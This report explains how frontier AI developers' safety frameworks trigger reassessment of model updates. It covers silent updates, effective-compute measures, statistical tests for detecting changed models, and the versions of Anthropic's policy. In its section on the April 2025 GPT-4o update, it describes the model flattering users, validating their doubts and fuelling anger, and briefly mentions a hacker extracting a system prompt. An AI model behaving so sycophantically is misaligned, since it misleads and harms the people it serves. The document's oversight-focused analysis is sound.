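# Checking whether frontier AI model updates were reassessed as developers' safety frameworks require

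## Model updates, safety frameworks and the three questions to ask

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies on severe risks. In its framework, a developer commits to testing its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and to adding protections when the results pass a set level. A few months after releasing a model, a developer may ship a better version under a slightly different number, or under the same name without notice. The framework determines whether the developer must then repeat the tests, but outsiders often struggle to see whether it did.

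An incremental update is any changed version of a model that has already been released. A point release is an incremental update with its own name, such as Claude Fable 5.1, which followed Fable 5. A silent update is one that the developer does not announce, or announces without saying what changed. A reassessment means testing a changed model again against the framework, and a reassessment trigger is the condition that requires it.

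### How a released model changes

In pretraining, a long and expensive run, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. In post-training, the developer trains it further, on far less data, to follow instructions, to reason, or to write in a certain manner. An update can keep the same pretrained model and redo only the post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company does this for ChatGPT. Staff fine-tune the pretrained model on good answers written by people or by other models. They then apply reinforcement learning, which rates the model's answers and makes the highly rated kinds more likely. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o this way between May 2024 and May 2025, all under the same name.

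Software firms that build on a model often access it through an alias, a fixed name that the developer can point at a different snapshot (a saved version) at any time. In March 2025 OpenAI pointed the alias chatgpt-4o-latest at a changed model, which took second place on the public leaderboard LM Arena. Willison (2025) considered it a significant upgrade and noted that its release notes consisted of a single tweet. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an o4-mini snapshot that was less than a week old because its monitoring tools had detected more flagged content, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

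Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger model's answers. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) discuss Orca, a small model that learned to imitate detailed explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This extra training took about 2.5% of the computing power used for Orca's original training. Afterwards, Orca roughly matched ChatGPT, which they estimate had needed about ten times as much computing power to train.

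Some updates involve no training. OpenAI's o3-pro, launched in June 2025, is o3 with more computation for each answer. OpenAI described the two as the same underlying model and referred readers to o3's safety document. Updates can also reduce thinking time. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking. It also shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake, and restored it on February 4.

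New tools can matter as much as new training. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools through a little fine-tuning. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts and mathematics, although Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 used about twenty times as much training compute.

### What a framework asks for

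OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each area, it sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. For instance, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help someone with only basic relevant training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may then release the model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

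To learn whether a model has reached a threshold, a developer carries out a full assessment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), this meant setting out who might do harm and how, testing the model for the skills they would need, and forecasting how far the results might rise before the next assessment. Testers also had to try to get dangerous help from the model, with enough resources to judge what a realistic attacker could achieve, and show that the results were not useful enough to pose the risk in question. Anthropic adopted a new version of the policy in February 2026, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of a later Anthropic safety document.

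That last task is called elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or fine-tuning. If the tester is careless, a strong model can score low because it refused the questions or ran out of time. OpenAI therefore tests a version that rarely refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available software for letting the model work in steps. Even so, it treats any single result as a lower bound on what users may later achieve.

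The developer measures an update against the baseline model, which is the last model to have had a full assessment. Testers also need to know which checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) they are testing, since the developer may release a different one. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the newer one was the first model to get through both of the institute's simulated computer networks from start to finish. A result from the older checkpoint would have been accurate for that checkpoint but out of date, even though both had the same model name.

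Developers report their findings in a system card, the safety document for a release (Google calls it a model card). Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 gives a conclusion for each threshold. The model does not cross the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic treats it as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones. An update may get a full card or an addendum, which is a short supplement to an earlier card. The full card for the point releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ran to more than 200 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

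### Effective compute

Some triggers are based on effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as if they were extra training compute. Suppose a developer has trained a baseline model that solves 40% of a set of hard programming problems, and knows from other models in the same family that four times the compute would have raised this to 55%. The developer then leaves the pretraining unchanged and improves the post-training until the model solves 55%. This update is a 4x increase in effective compute, even if the extra training used only a hundredth of the compute of the original run.

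Anthropic defined the term similarly in 2025 and added that how to measure it was an open research question. Davidson and colleagues use a similar measure, the compute-equivalent gain. In one of their estimates, a model with about 200 times the training compute of a smaller one scored 72% on a mathematics test, while the smaller model scored 52%. A better way of choosing among the smaller model's candidate answers raised its score by 8 points. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, closing 8 points of the 20-point gap is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

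The estimated gain depends heavily on the test. When Google researchers fine-tuned a model on carefully cleaned scientific papers, this method put the gain at about 5x on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and about 1,700x on the harder MATH benchmark. Davidson and colleagues themselves found some of the estimates from this exercise implausibly high. An effective-compute figure is therefore hard to interpret without a named task, and a developer who wants a low figure can to some extent choose a task that gives one.

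### Required, carried out, published

In public arguments about model updates, people tend to confuse three questions: whether a reassessment was required, whether the developer carried it out, and whether the developer published the results.

The three questions call for different evidence. Whether a reassessment was required depends on the framework in force on the day of release and on an estimate of how much the model had gained in capability. Whether staff ran the tests is a fact about the company's internal work. Anyone can check whether the results were published, but the duty to publish is separate from the duty to test and may be narrower. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers and promises to release results for "major deployments". OpenAI's account of how it updates ChatGPT likewise described safety checks before each release and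 public system cards for "big new launches".

OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, makes finer distinctions. It distinguishes a full risk assessment from the "light touch evaluations" that the company may run when it releases an updated model, and treats the decision to revise the model's formal report as separate from both.

A hypothetical example shows how the three questions can have different answers for the same release. A developer fully assesses its model Heron 4 in January. In June it releases Heron 4.1 with a blog post and no safety document. Its framework requires a reassessment after a 4x increase in effective compute over the baseline.

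Suppose that Heron 4.1 has gained 5x, and that staff reran every test in May and sent the results to the chief executive. The developer did the reassessment its framework required but did not publish it, which breaks a commitment only if the developer had promised to publish. Now suppose the same 5x gain, but nobody ran the tests. This breaches the framework. An outsider would see a blog post and no document in both cases, and also if Heron 4.1 had gained only 1.5x and needed no tests.

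Or the developer might publish an addendum for Heron 4.1 after a gain of only 1.5x, even though nothing required it to. If Heron 4.2 is then released without one, a critic may assume the earlier addendum was required and wrongly conclude that the developer has lapsed.

A published document shows less about a model update if its test results come from an earlier version. For o3-pro, OpenAI referred readers to the o3 system card, which predates o3-pro but reports test results for the same underlying model. The card does not establish whether o3-pro's longer thinking time met the safety framework's trigger for new tests.

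### Whether small updates should be exempt

Under every trigger, some updates go without a full assessment, for good reasons. Full assessments are slow and need people with scarce skills. OpenAI's deeper tests can include laboratory studies and attempts by outside experts to misuse the model, and in 2025 Anthropic aimed to finish within about a month of a model becoming due for assessment. GPT-4o alone had five major updates in a year. Many updates also have no evident effect on dangerous abilities. In May 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 Instant to make its answers easier to read and less reliant on bullet points. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a similar update to GPT-5.2 Instant that February as "Not a huge change", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026).

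Distillation needs a stronger teacher model, so it cannot make the largest models more capable. If the teacher fell short of a threshold, the distilled model probably will too, and OpenAI ordinarily asks for no additional safety measures in that case unless it has reason to suspect a significant jump in capability. A sound full assessment should also leave a margin for later improvements. Anthropic's testers had to judge whether a model would stay below the thresholds even after outsiders had improved it by widely available means, so a modest improvement by Anthropic itself could fall within that margin.

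However, small improvements can add up. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that frontier companies regularly find improvements worth about 1.2x in compute, sometimes 2x and once in a while 10x. If the gains multiply, eight improvements of 1.2x come to 4.3x. A developer that compares each version only with the previous one will find eight minor updates, even though the eighth version is a large change from the baseline model.

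Post-training can also raise ability sharply in a single step. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that the move to reasoning models, which spend more time working through a problem before they answer, improved results on three science and mathematics tests as much as an increase in training compute on the order of 10x would have. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed in 2023 were worth more than a 5x increase in training compute on some benchmark, typically for less than 1% of the original training cost. The individual figures are weak because they come from other researchers, who may have picked flattering benchmarks, but the overall pattern of large gains for little money is harder to dismiss.

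Extra computation at answer time has a more uneven effect. McFadyen and colleagues let six models use far more tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) than testers usually allow. Average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, though the gains varied widely between models. Scores barely changed on a medical benchmark and one of two programming benchmarks. On a separate set of 71 cybersecurity exercises, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Cybersecurity is an area that developers track under their frameworks, so letting a model think longer cannot safely be treated as a minor change there.

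Developers also misjudge the effects of small updates. In April 2025 OpenAI made several changes to GPT-4o that had each looked beneficial alone. Together they seem to have made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it withdrew the new version within days. It wrote afterwards that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". The episode is a reason not to exempt an update from reassessment based on what its developer expects. It concerned the model's manners and judgement, though, and is not evidence that tests have ever missed a dangerous ability introduced by an update.

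Developers have mostly responded with a cheap screen, a set of automated tests used to decide whether a model needs the full assessment. This addresses the objection about cost, and it means developers measure what an update can do instead of relying on expectations. The screen works only if the tests allow enough computation to show the update's capabilities. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models' lead over older ones usually grows with larger compute budgets, so a screen with a tight limit will tend to understate the improvement.

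## Finding out that a model has changed

A reviewer has to show that a model was updated, and when, before asking whether the update needed a reassessment. Developers announce many updates. To detect the others, a reviewer can send the model the same prompts on two dates and test whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain.

### What developers declare

The quickest record to check is the changelog for a developer's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. OpenAI's *Changelog* has six entries between 5 May and 24 November 2026 about chat-latest, an alias for a model then in use in ChatGPT. The entries are dated but do not describe what changed. The ChatGPT release notes can provide that information. For example, one entry is dated 28 May, and in the release notes for that day OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 Instant update that made answers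 easier to read.

Developers sometimes change a model without changing its name. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. In February of that year, it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and stated that the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, had not changed. Statements like this are worth saving because, if true, they rule out new training.

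Some model names give customers more assurance than others that the version behind them will stay the same. OpenAI offers snapshots so that customers can lock in one version and its behaviour stays consistent. Many older snapshots have a date in the name, as in gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only the undated gpt-6-astra under snapshots. Even when a snapshot is dated, its release date may not be when most customers received the new version. OpenAI released a new snapshot of gpt-realtime-mini, a voice model, on 15 December 2025 and pointed the undated name at it four weeks later.

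Anthropic makes a firmer commitment. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID stands for one fixed snapshot, and any new version gets a new ID. IDs have had no date since the Claude 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but is a fixed model. Earlier models do have aliases, which Anthropic typically pointed to a new snapshot within a week of its release, as its *Models overview* explained. The commitment does not cover the software around the model, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic. Anthropic may change these at any time, with small effects on behaviour.

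Google tells developers only that its stable models "usually don't change". Its "latest" aliases switch to the new model with each release, after two weeks' notice by email. Names that include a date can also be redirected to a different model. In April 2025 Google released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25. From 6 May it routed requests for that name to a newer preview, and by 26 June it was routing them to the stable Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a customer who kept using the same name used three models in three months. In October 2026 Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a stable model released eight weeks earlier, to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

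Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, calls this kind of replacement "product drift". In "version drift", the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs, for instance through new safety filters or default settings. Neither change is visible in the response to a request. Facchini had models from several providers decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. One model was still available under the same name a year later, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

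Developers announce a model's retirement in deprecation notices, from which a reviewer can learn how long the old version will remain available for comparison. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a minimum notice of six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI shut down the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 in March 2026 and the June 2023 snapshot in October 2026. It plans to shut down the original snapshots of o3 and GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. After a snapshot is shut down, outsiders can compare a newer model only with answers that somebody saved from the old one.

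Developers can also edit their documentation, so a reviewer should look for archived copies. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, used the Internet Archive to reconstruct providers' pages from twelve, six, three and one months earlier. They scored nine companies on how well they disclose changes to models in service. All nine had versioned names, but only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias pointed to. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one described in its safety documents. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points out of 37; Anthropic had 20 and Google 18. One rater scored the companies and a co-author then checked the evidence, so small differences between companies mean little.

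### Comparing answers from two dates

If the documents don't show whether the model has changed, the reviewer can test the model itself. The reviewer first fixes a set of prompts and every setting that affects the answers, such as the maximum length and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Because a model rarely gives the same answer every time, the reviewer sends each prompt several times on the first date, saves the answers, and repeats the procedure on the second date.

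It also helps to collect two batches on the first date and compare them. If the test finds a difference between them, the cause is ordinary variation in the service, and a difference between the two dates would not prove that the model changed. A reviewer should read the terms of service before starting, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage outside testing.

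Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this comparison. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two sets of samples. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token, so "the cat sat" and "the dog sat" have a similarity of 2 if each word is one token. For a single prompt, the statistic is:

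MMD = (average similarity among old answers) + (average similarity among new answers) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new answers)

Suppose old answers share 12 tokens with each other on average, and so do new answers, but an old and a new answer share only 9. The statistic is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the model had not changed, an old and a new answer would also share about 12 tokens, and the statistic would be close to 0. With several prompts, the test compares only answers to the same prompt, then averages the results across prompts.

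To judge whether 6 is large, the reviewer shuffles all the answers together, splits them into a fake "old" set and a fake "new" set, and recalculates the statistic. The reviewer does this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce 6 or more, so if 12 do, the p-value is 0.012. Under the usual 5% limit, the reviewer would conclude that the real old and new answers came from different distributions.

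Gao and colleagues tried the test on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The alterations were watermarking and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. They used 25 prompts, each the beginning of a Wikipedia passage, and drew an average of ten answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt from each version. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. One audit of a commercial service cost less than $1.

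Two of their other results are closer to a model update. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of code, and the test detected the change more than half the time, even though the prompts had nothing to do with code. They also compared Llama-3 8B with its successor, Llama-3.1 8B, using a harder version of the test that compares characters instead of tokens, and it had a power of 76%. A reviewer who uses so few answers should therefore expect to miss some point releases.

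Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) reported weaker results in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* For the smaller models they tested, the power to detect quantization stayed below 20% and was often near 5%, no better than the rate of false alarms. They also measured large distances between copies of the same model running on different software. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative that ranks each token of an answer by its probability in a reference copy of the model, but testers have to run that copy on their own computers. Outsiders have no such copy of closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

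Repeated testing also needs a safeguard against false alarms. At the 5% level, one comparison in twenty raises a false alarm when nothing has changed, so daily testing for a year would produce about 18. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports false alarm rates for a related problem, monitoring systems that grade model output. Repeated tests without correction raised a false alarm in 67% of runs on one dataset and 75% on another, compared with about 3% for a test designed for continuous use.

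The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of planned comparisons, which gives a limit of about 0.4% each for twelve monthly checks. For monitoring with no fixed end, *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) proposes e-values, which are running scores whose average stays at or below 1 as long as the model doesn't change. In the standard sequential form, the chance that an e-value ever reaches 20 without a change is at most 5%, however often the reviewer checks it.

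### Tracking token probabilities

Before it produces each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could produce. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, which reveal much more about the model than the chosen token does. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that uses these logarithms to detect model changes and needs only the prompt "x" and one token of output.

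The log probabilities vary from one request to the next, partly because servers process many users' requests together. So the tester repeats the request, ten times per version in the experiments, and averages each token's log probability. The statistic is the average absolute difference between the old and new versions' averages, and the tester gets the p-value by shuffling, as before.

Chauvin and colleagues tested each method's sensitivity on 58 slightly altered versions of each of five open-weight models. They scored how reliably a method rated an altered model as more different from the original than an unaltered copy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The token-probability method scored 0.915 and the MMD test 0.670. It often detected a single step of fine-tuning but did poorly with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights. At GPT-4.1's prices, sampling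 every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with the token-probability method and $146 with the MMD test. The largest of the five models had only 8 billion parameters, and nobody outside the companies can repeat the experiment on a frontier model.

They also watched 189 commercial endpoints (a model as served by a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, and none at the 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran itself. No company confirmed any of the suspected changes. The researchers wrote to some of the providers, but xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details.

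This method is becoming harder to use on frontier models. GPT-4.1 returned token probabilities, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a substitute that needs only the model's output. The tester finds prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are almost tied, then sets the temperature low so that a slight change in the model shifts which token it tends to produce. This costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives. However, GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature either, and Google deprecated its temperature setting in July 2026. For such models, a reviewer may have to compare whole answers at the default settings, which is slower and less sensitive.

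### The 2023 study of drift in ChatGPT

Before these tests existed, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at it. GPT-4 also became less likely to answer sensitive questions, and both models made more formatting mistakes when writing code. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), ordinary variation was much smaller. When the researchers repeated questions to the same version, its answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

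The study is good evidence that a service can change greatly within three months, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 had become less capable by June. Many readers took the results as proof that it had. Critics objected that the study had measured changed behaviour, not changed ability, and the details support them. A model that gives the same answer every time will score about 50% on an even mix of primes and composites, regardless of what it can work out when prompted differently. Correct code can fail a test because the model wrapped it in extra formatting. The researchers considered a weaker tendency to follow instructions a common factor behind many of the shifts. A rise in scores would have been just as ambiguous as evidence of a change in ability.

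### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o reached all ChatGPT users between 24 and 25 April 2025. It combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

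OpenAI had run its usual checks: automated tests of skills and personality, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety tests focused mostly on malicious use, and a trial with a small share of the public. The automated results were generally good, and trial users liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the trial results. OpenAI wrote that it tests "potentially frontier models" for dangerous abilities such as helping with bioweapons, but it did not say whether this update counted as one.

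By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI edited the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* noted that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI then changed its launch reviews. It committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even when trial results look good. It added tests for sycophancy, promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. That last promise helps outsiders notice updates, but none of the changes affected when OpenAI must retest a model for dangerous abilities.

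### What a detected change leaves open

Users noticed that GPT-4o had changed, but they could not see why. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt of the sycophantic version. He compared it with the prompt in use after the rollback and found differences that could have caused the flattery. OpenAI had edited the prompt, but as an emergency response to the flattery, which it attributed to the model's training.

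Statistical tests leave the same uncertainty. Chauvin and colleagues state that their method cannot distinguish a new model from new serving software or hardware. The distinction matters because, under most reassessment triggers, a retrained model counts very differently from a faster server. Comparing providers can narrow down the cause. If the same snapshot's outputs change on one company's servers but not on another's, the host is the more likely cause.

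The size of a difference is also a poor guide to whether a model's ability rose. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that were supposed to be running the Llama weights Meta had released, and found that 11 differed from Meta's version. Some differed from it more than an entirely different model would have. A large difference can therefore come from the way a company runs a model, while a small one could hide a real gain on a few dangerous tasks that the prompts didn't cover. To learn whether ability rose, a reviewer needs capability scores for both versions and a way to convert the difference into effective compute.

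## Finding the rule in force: Anthropic

A reviewer has to judge a release by the version of the framework in force on the release date. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Some versions kept the same reassessment triggers, while others changed them so much that the same update could need a full assessment one week and none the next.

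Anthropic lists the versions of its safety framework and their effective dates on a public page, and links a redline (a copy with the changes marked) for some of them. Under version 2.2, it had to publish a new text before the changes took effect. Since version 3.0, it may publish on the effective date, so a reviewer looking at a model released that same day should save both the old and new texts.

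| Versions | In force from | What called for a new assessment or analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Three months since the last evaluation, and probably also a 4x gain in effective compute |
| 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 15 October 2024, 31 March 2025, 14 May 2025 | A 4x gain in effective compute over the last fully assessed model, six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation gains, or an officer's decision |
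| 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 24 February, 2 April and 29 April 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate discussion of any public model "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, and of some internal models within 30 days |
| 3.3, 3.4 | 26 May and 8 July 2026 | The same schedule, but Anthropic compares a new model with every model whose risks it has already analysed in public |

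### Version 1.0

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic promised to test periodically for warning signs of ASL-3 and to pause training before a model's abilities outstripped the security measures in place.

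The definition of ASL-3 partly accounted for updates. A model counted as ASL-3 if it could reach that level with extra post-training that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. A sound test of the original model would therefore have covered much of what a low-cost later update could add. However, the commitments were mainly about future, more powerful versions of Claude, and Anthropic stated that they did not alter current uses of Claude.

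The changelog in later versions of Anthropic's policy gives the original testing interval as three months. It lists no change to the 4x multiple, so that figure probably dates from 2023 too. Anyone judging a release from the policy's first year should confirm it in the "Evaluation Protocol" section of version 1.0. That version also set a 6x safety buffer between the tested model and the dangerous level. If the buffer held and Anthropic tested at every 4x increase, a model that passed would still be below that level at its next test.

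The buffer proved hard to apply. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the 6x margin, and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. One round of tests had also finished three days late. Anthropic concluded that the three-month interval led its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer.

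### The two stages of version 2

Version 2.0 introduced a two-stage procedure, and versions 2.1 and 2.2 kept the same triggers. Claude Opus 4.1, for instance, was released under version 2.2.

The first stage was a preliminary assessment of new models and, as needed, existing ones. Its purpose was to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. Under the definition that Anthropic adopted in 2024, either of these conditions was enough:

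- The model had gained 4x or more in effective compute, as measured by automated tests in areas relevant to the risks.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated, measured in calendar time.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. Otherwise, for a model below the line, "no further testing is necessary".

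Anthropic had to compare each update with the last fully assessed model, regardless of any updates in between. This baseline helped account for small gains that add up over several updates.

The six-month condition is the more relevant one for most point releases. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, on a weighted mix of data such as coding and science. It had no measure for gains from fine-tuning, better prompting or better software for agents, so it used a time limit instead. An update that reused an old pretrained model could still show a 4x gain on the automated tests, but Anthropic intended the time limit to cover this kind of improvement. It promised to test models "routinely" but did not specify how often the preliminary check had to happen.

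A model that met either condition went on to the second stage, the comprehensive assessment. Its four parts were threat model mapping (working out who might do harm and how), evaluations, elicitation and forecasting. Anthropic had to make a compelling case that the mapping left no substantial risk untested. Staff had to check that a low score reflected the model's ability and not a fault in the test. They also had to test versions without the safety training that might hide an ability. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. The forecasts could be informal estimates.

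Anthropic's staff then wrote a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the model was far enough below the thresholds. If they could not show that it was, Anthropic had to treat the model as though it had crossed the thresholds and strengthen its safeguards.

Anthropic aimed to finish this work within about a month, counting from the day the model became notably more capable, not from its release. A new model could cross the 4x line during training. Anthropic could deploy it only if it was far enough below the thresholds or had the stronger safeguards, so in practice it had to finish the assessment first. An existing model that reached the six-month limit was already in service and would presumably have stayed in service during testing.

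The minor versions changed what an assessment had to cover. In version 2.1, Anthropic added a threshold for substantially helping state weapons programmes and split its single threshold for AI research into two. An assessment from early March 2025 therefore had to address two thresholds, while one from April had to address four. No version 2 text set a formal threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic could test for them before or after deployment, so a system card without cyber results on release day was not evidence of a breach.

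A reviewer who reads only the policy may also miss promises that Anthropic made elsewhere. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic separately committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage by each future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 of the policy took effect.

### What outsiders could check under version 2

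The time limit was the easiest part to check, because it required only the dates of the last comprehensive assessment and the update. The 4x condition set a numerical threshold, so an outsider could estimate the gain from public benchmarks and argue that it was well above or below that threshold. The estimate could not be exact, because the policy did not name the automated tests or give their weights, and Anthropic reserved the right to replace effective compute with another measure. Where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive.

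It was harder to establish whether an assessment had taken place. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its Capability Reports when it deployed a model, but an update below the threshold needed no report. A missing summary was therefore ambiguous, and only the dates, or an estimated gain far from 4x, could help a reviewer interpret it. Anthropic had also committed to an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year.

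### Version 3: Risk Reports and off-cycle analyses

Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. Anthropic removed the preliminary assessment, the 4x multiple, the six-month limit on accumulated gains and the four-part comprehensive assessment. In their place it committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models. For each model, Anthropic has to give evidence about capabilities and behaviour, including test results, and describe the safeguards. It also has to assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic may analyse similar models as a group if it explains why.

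Risk Reports do not come out with each new model, so version 3.0 added two rules for the time between reports. If Anthropic publicly deployed a model that it judged "significantly more capable" than any in the latest Risk Report, the first rule required it to publish a discussion, in the system card or elsewhere, of how the model affected the report's analysis.

The second rule concerned models that Anthropic used internally. If Anthropic determined that such a model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, it had 30 days to publish a similar discussion. The rule applied automatically to any model that Anthropic was using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Version 2 had no equivalent requirement to publish. Under version 2.2, Anthropic instead expected to share evaluation details about undeployed models with a US government body.

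In version 3.1, Anthropic kept both deadlines but changed what internal models are compared with, from its public models to the models in earlier Risk Reports. According to the changelog, version 3.2 dealt with the powers of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy.

Version 3.3 matters more for point releases. Its changelog entry records only that Anthropic refined its approach to "off-cycle updates", the analyses it publishes between Risk Reports. The full wording is in version 3.4, whose changelog lists no further change to this rule. Anthropic now has to publish an off-cycle analysis only if the new model is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly, whether in a Risk Report, a system card or another document.

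Suppose the latest Risk Report covers model A. Anthropic then releases model B, which is far more capable, and analyses its risks in a system card. A month later it releases B.1, which is slightly more capable than B. Under version 3.0, B.1 would have needed a published discussion because it was far more capable than A. Version 3.3 includes B in the baseline, so B.1 needs no published discussion until the next Risk Report.

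Small gains can still add up to a trigger under the newer rule. If Anthropic publishes no analysis of B.1, B.2 or B.3, B remains the baseline and their combined gains are measured against it. But the wording may leave a gap, because a model joins the baseline once Anthropic has publicly analysed its risks in chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment "or" automated research. Read literally, an analysis of one of these would be enough, even if the system card barely covered the others.

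By version 3.4, the rule for internal models had also narrowed to cover only risks from misalignment and automated research. An unreleased model would therefore not trigger the 30-day deadline just by being much better at designing biological weapons.

### Why Anthropic changed the rule

Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 of its policy as a way to keep what had worked, fix what had not, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The new version's main argument is that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

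That argument concerns pausing and costly safeguards. It gives little reason to drop a numerical trigger for testing, because a company can measure its own models whatever its competitors do. Testing takes time and skilled staff, but version 2 had already addressed that by exempting smaller updates.

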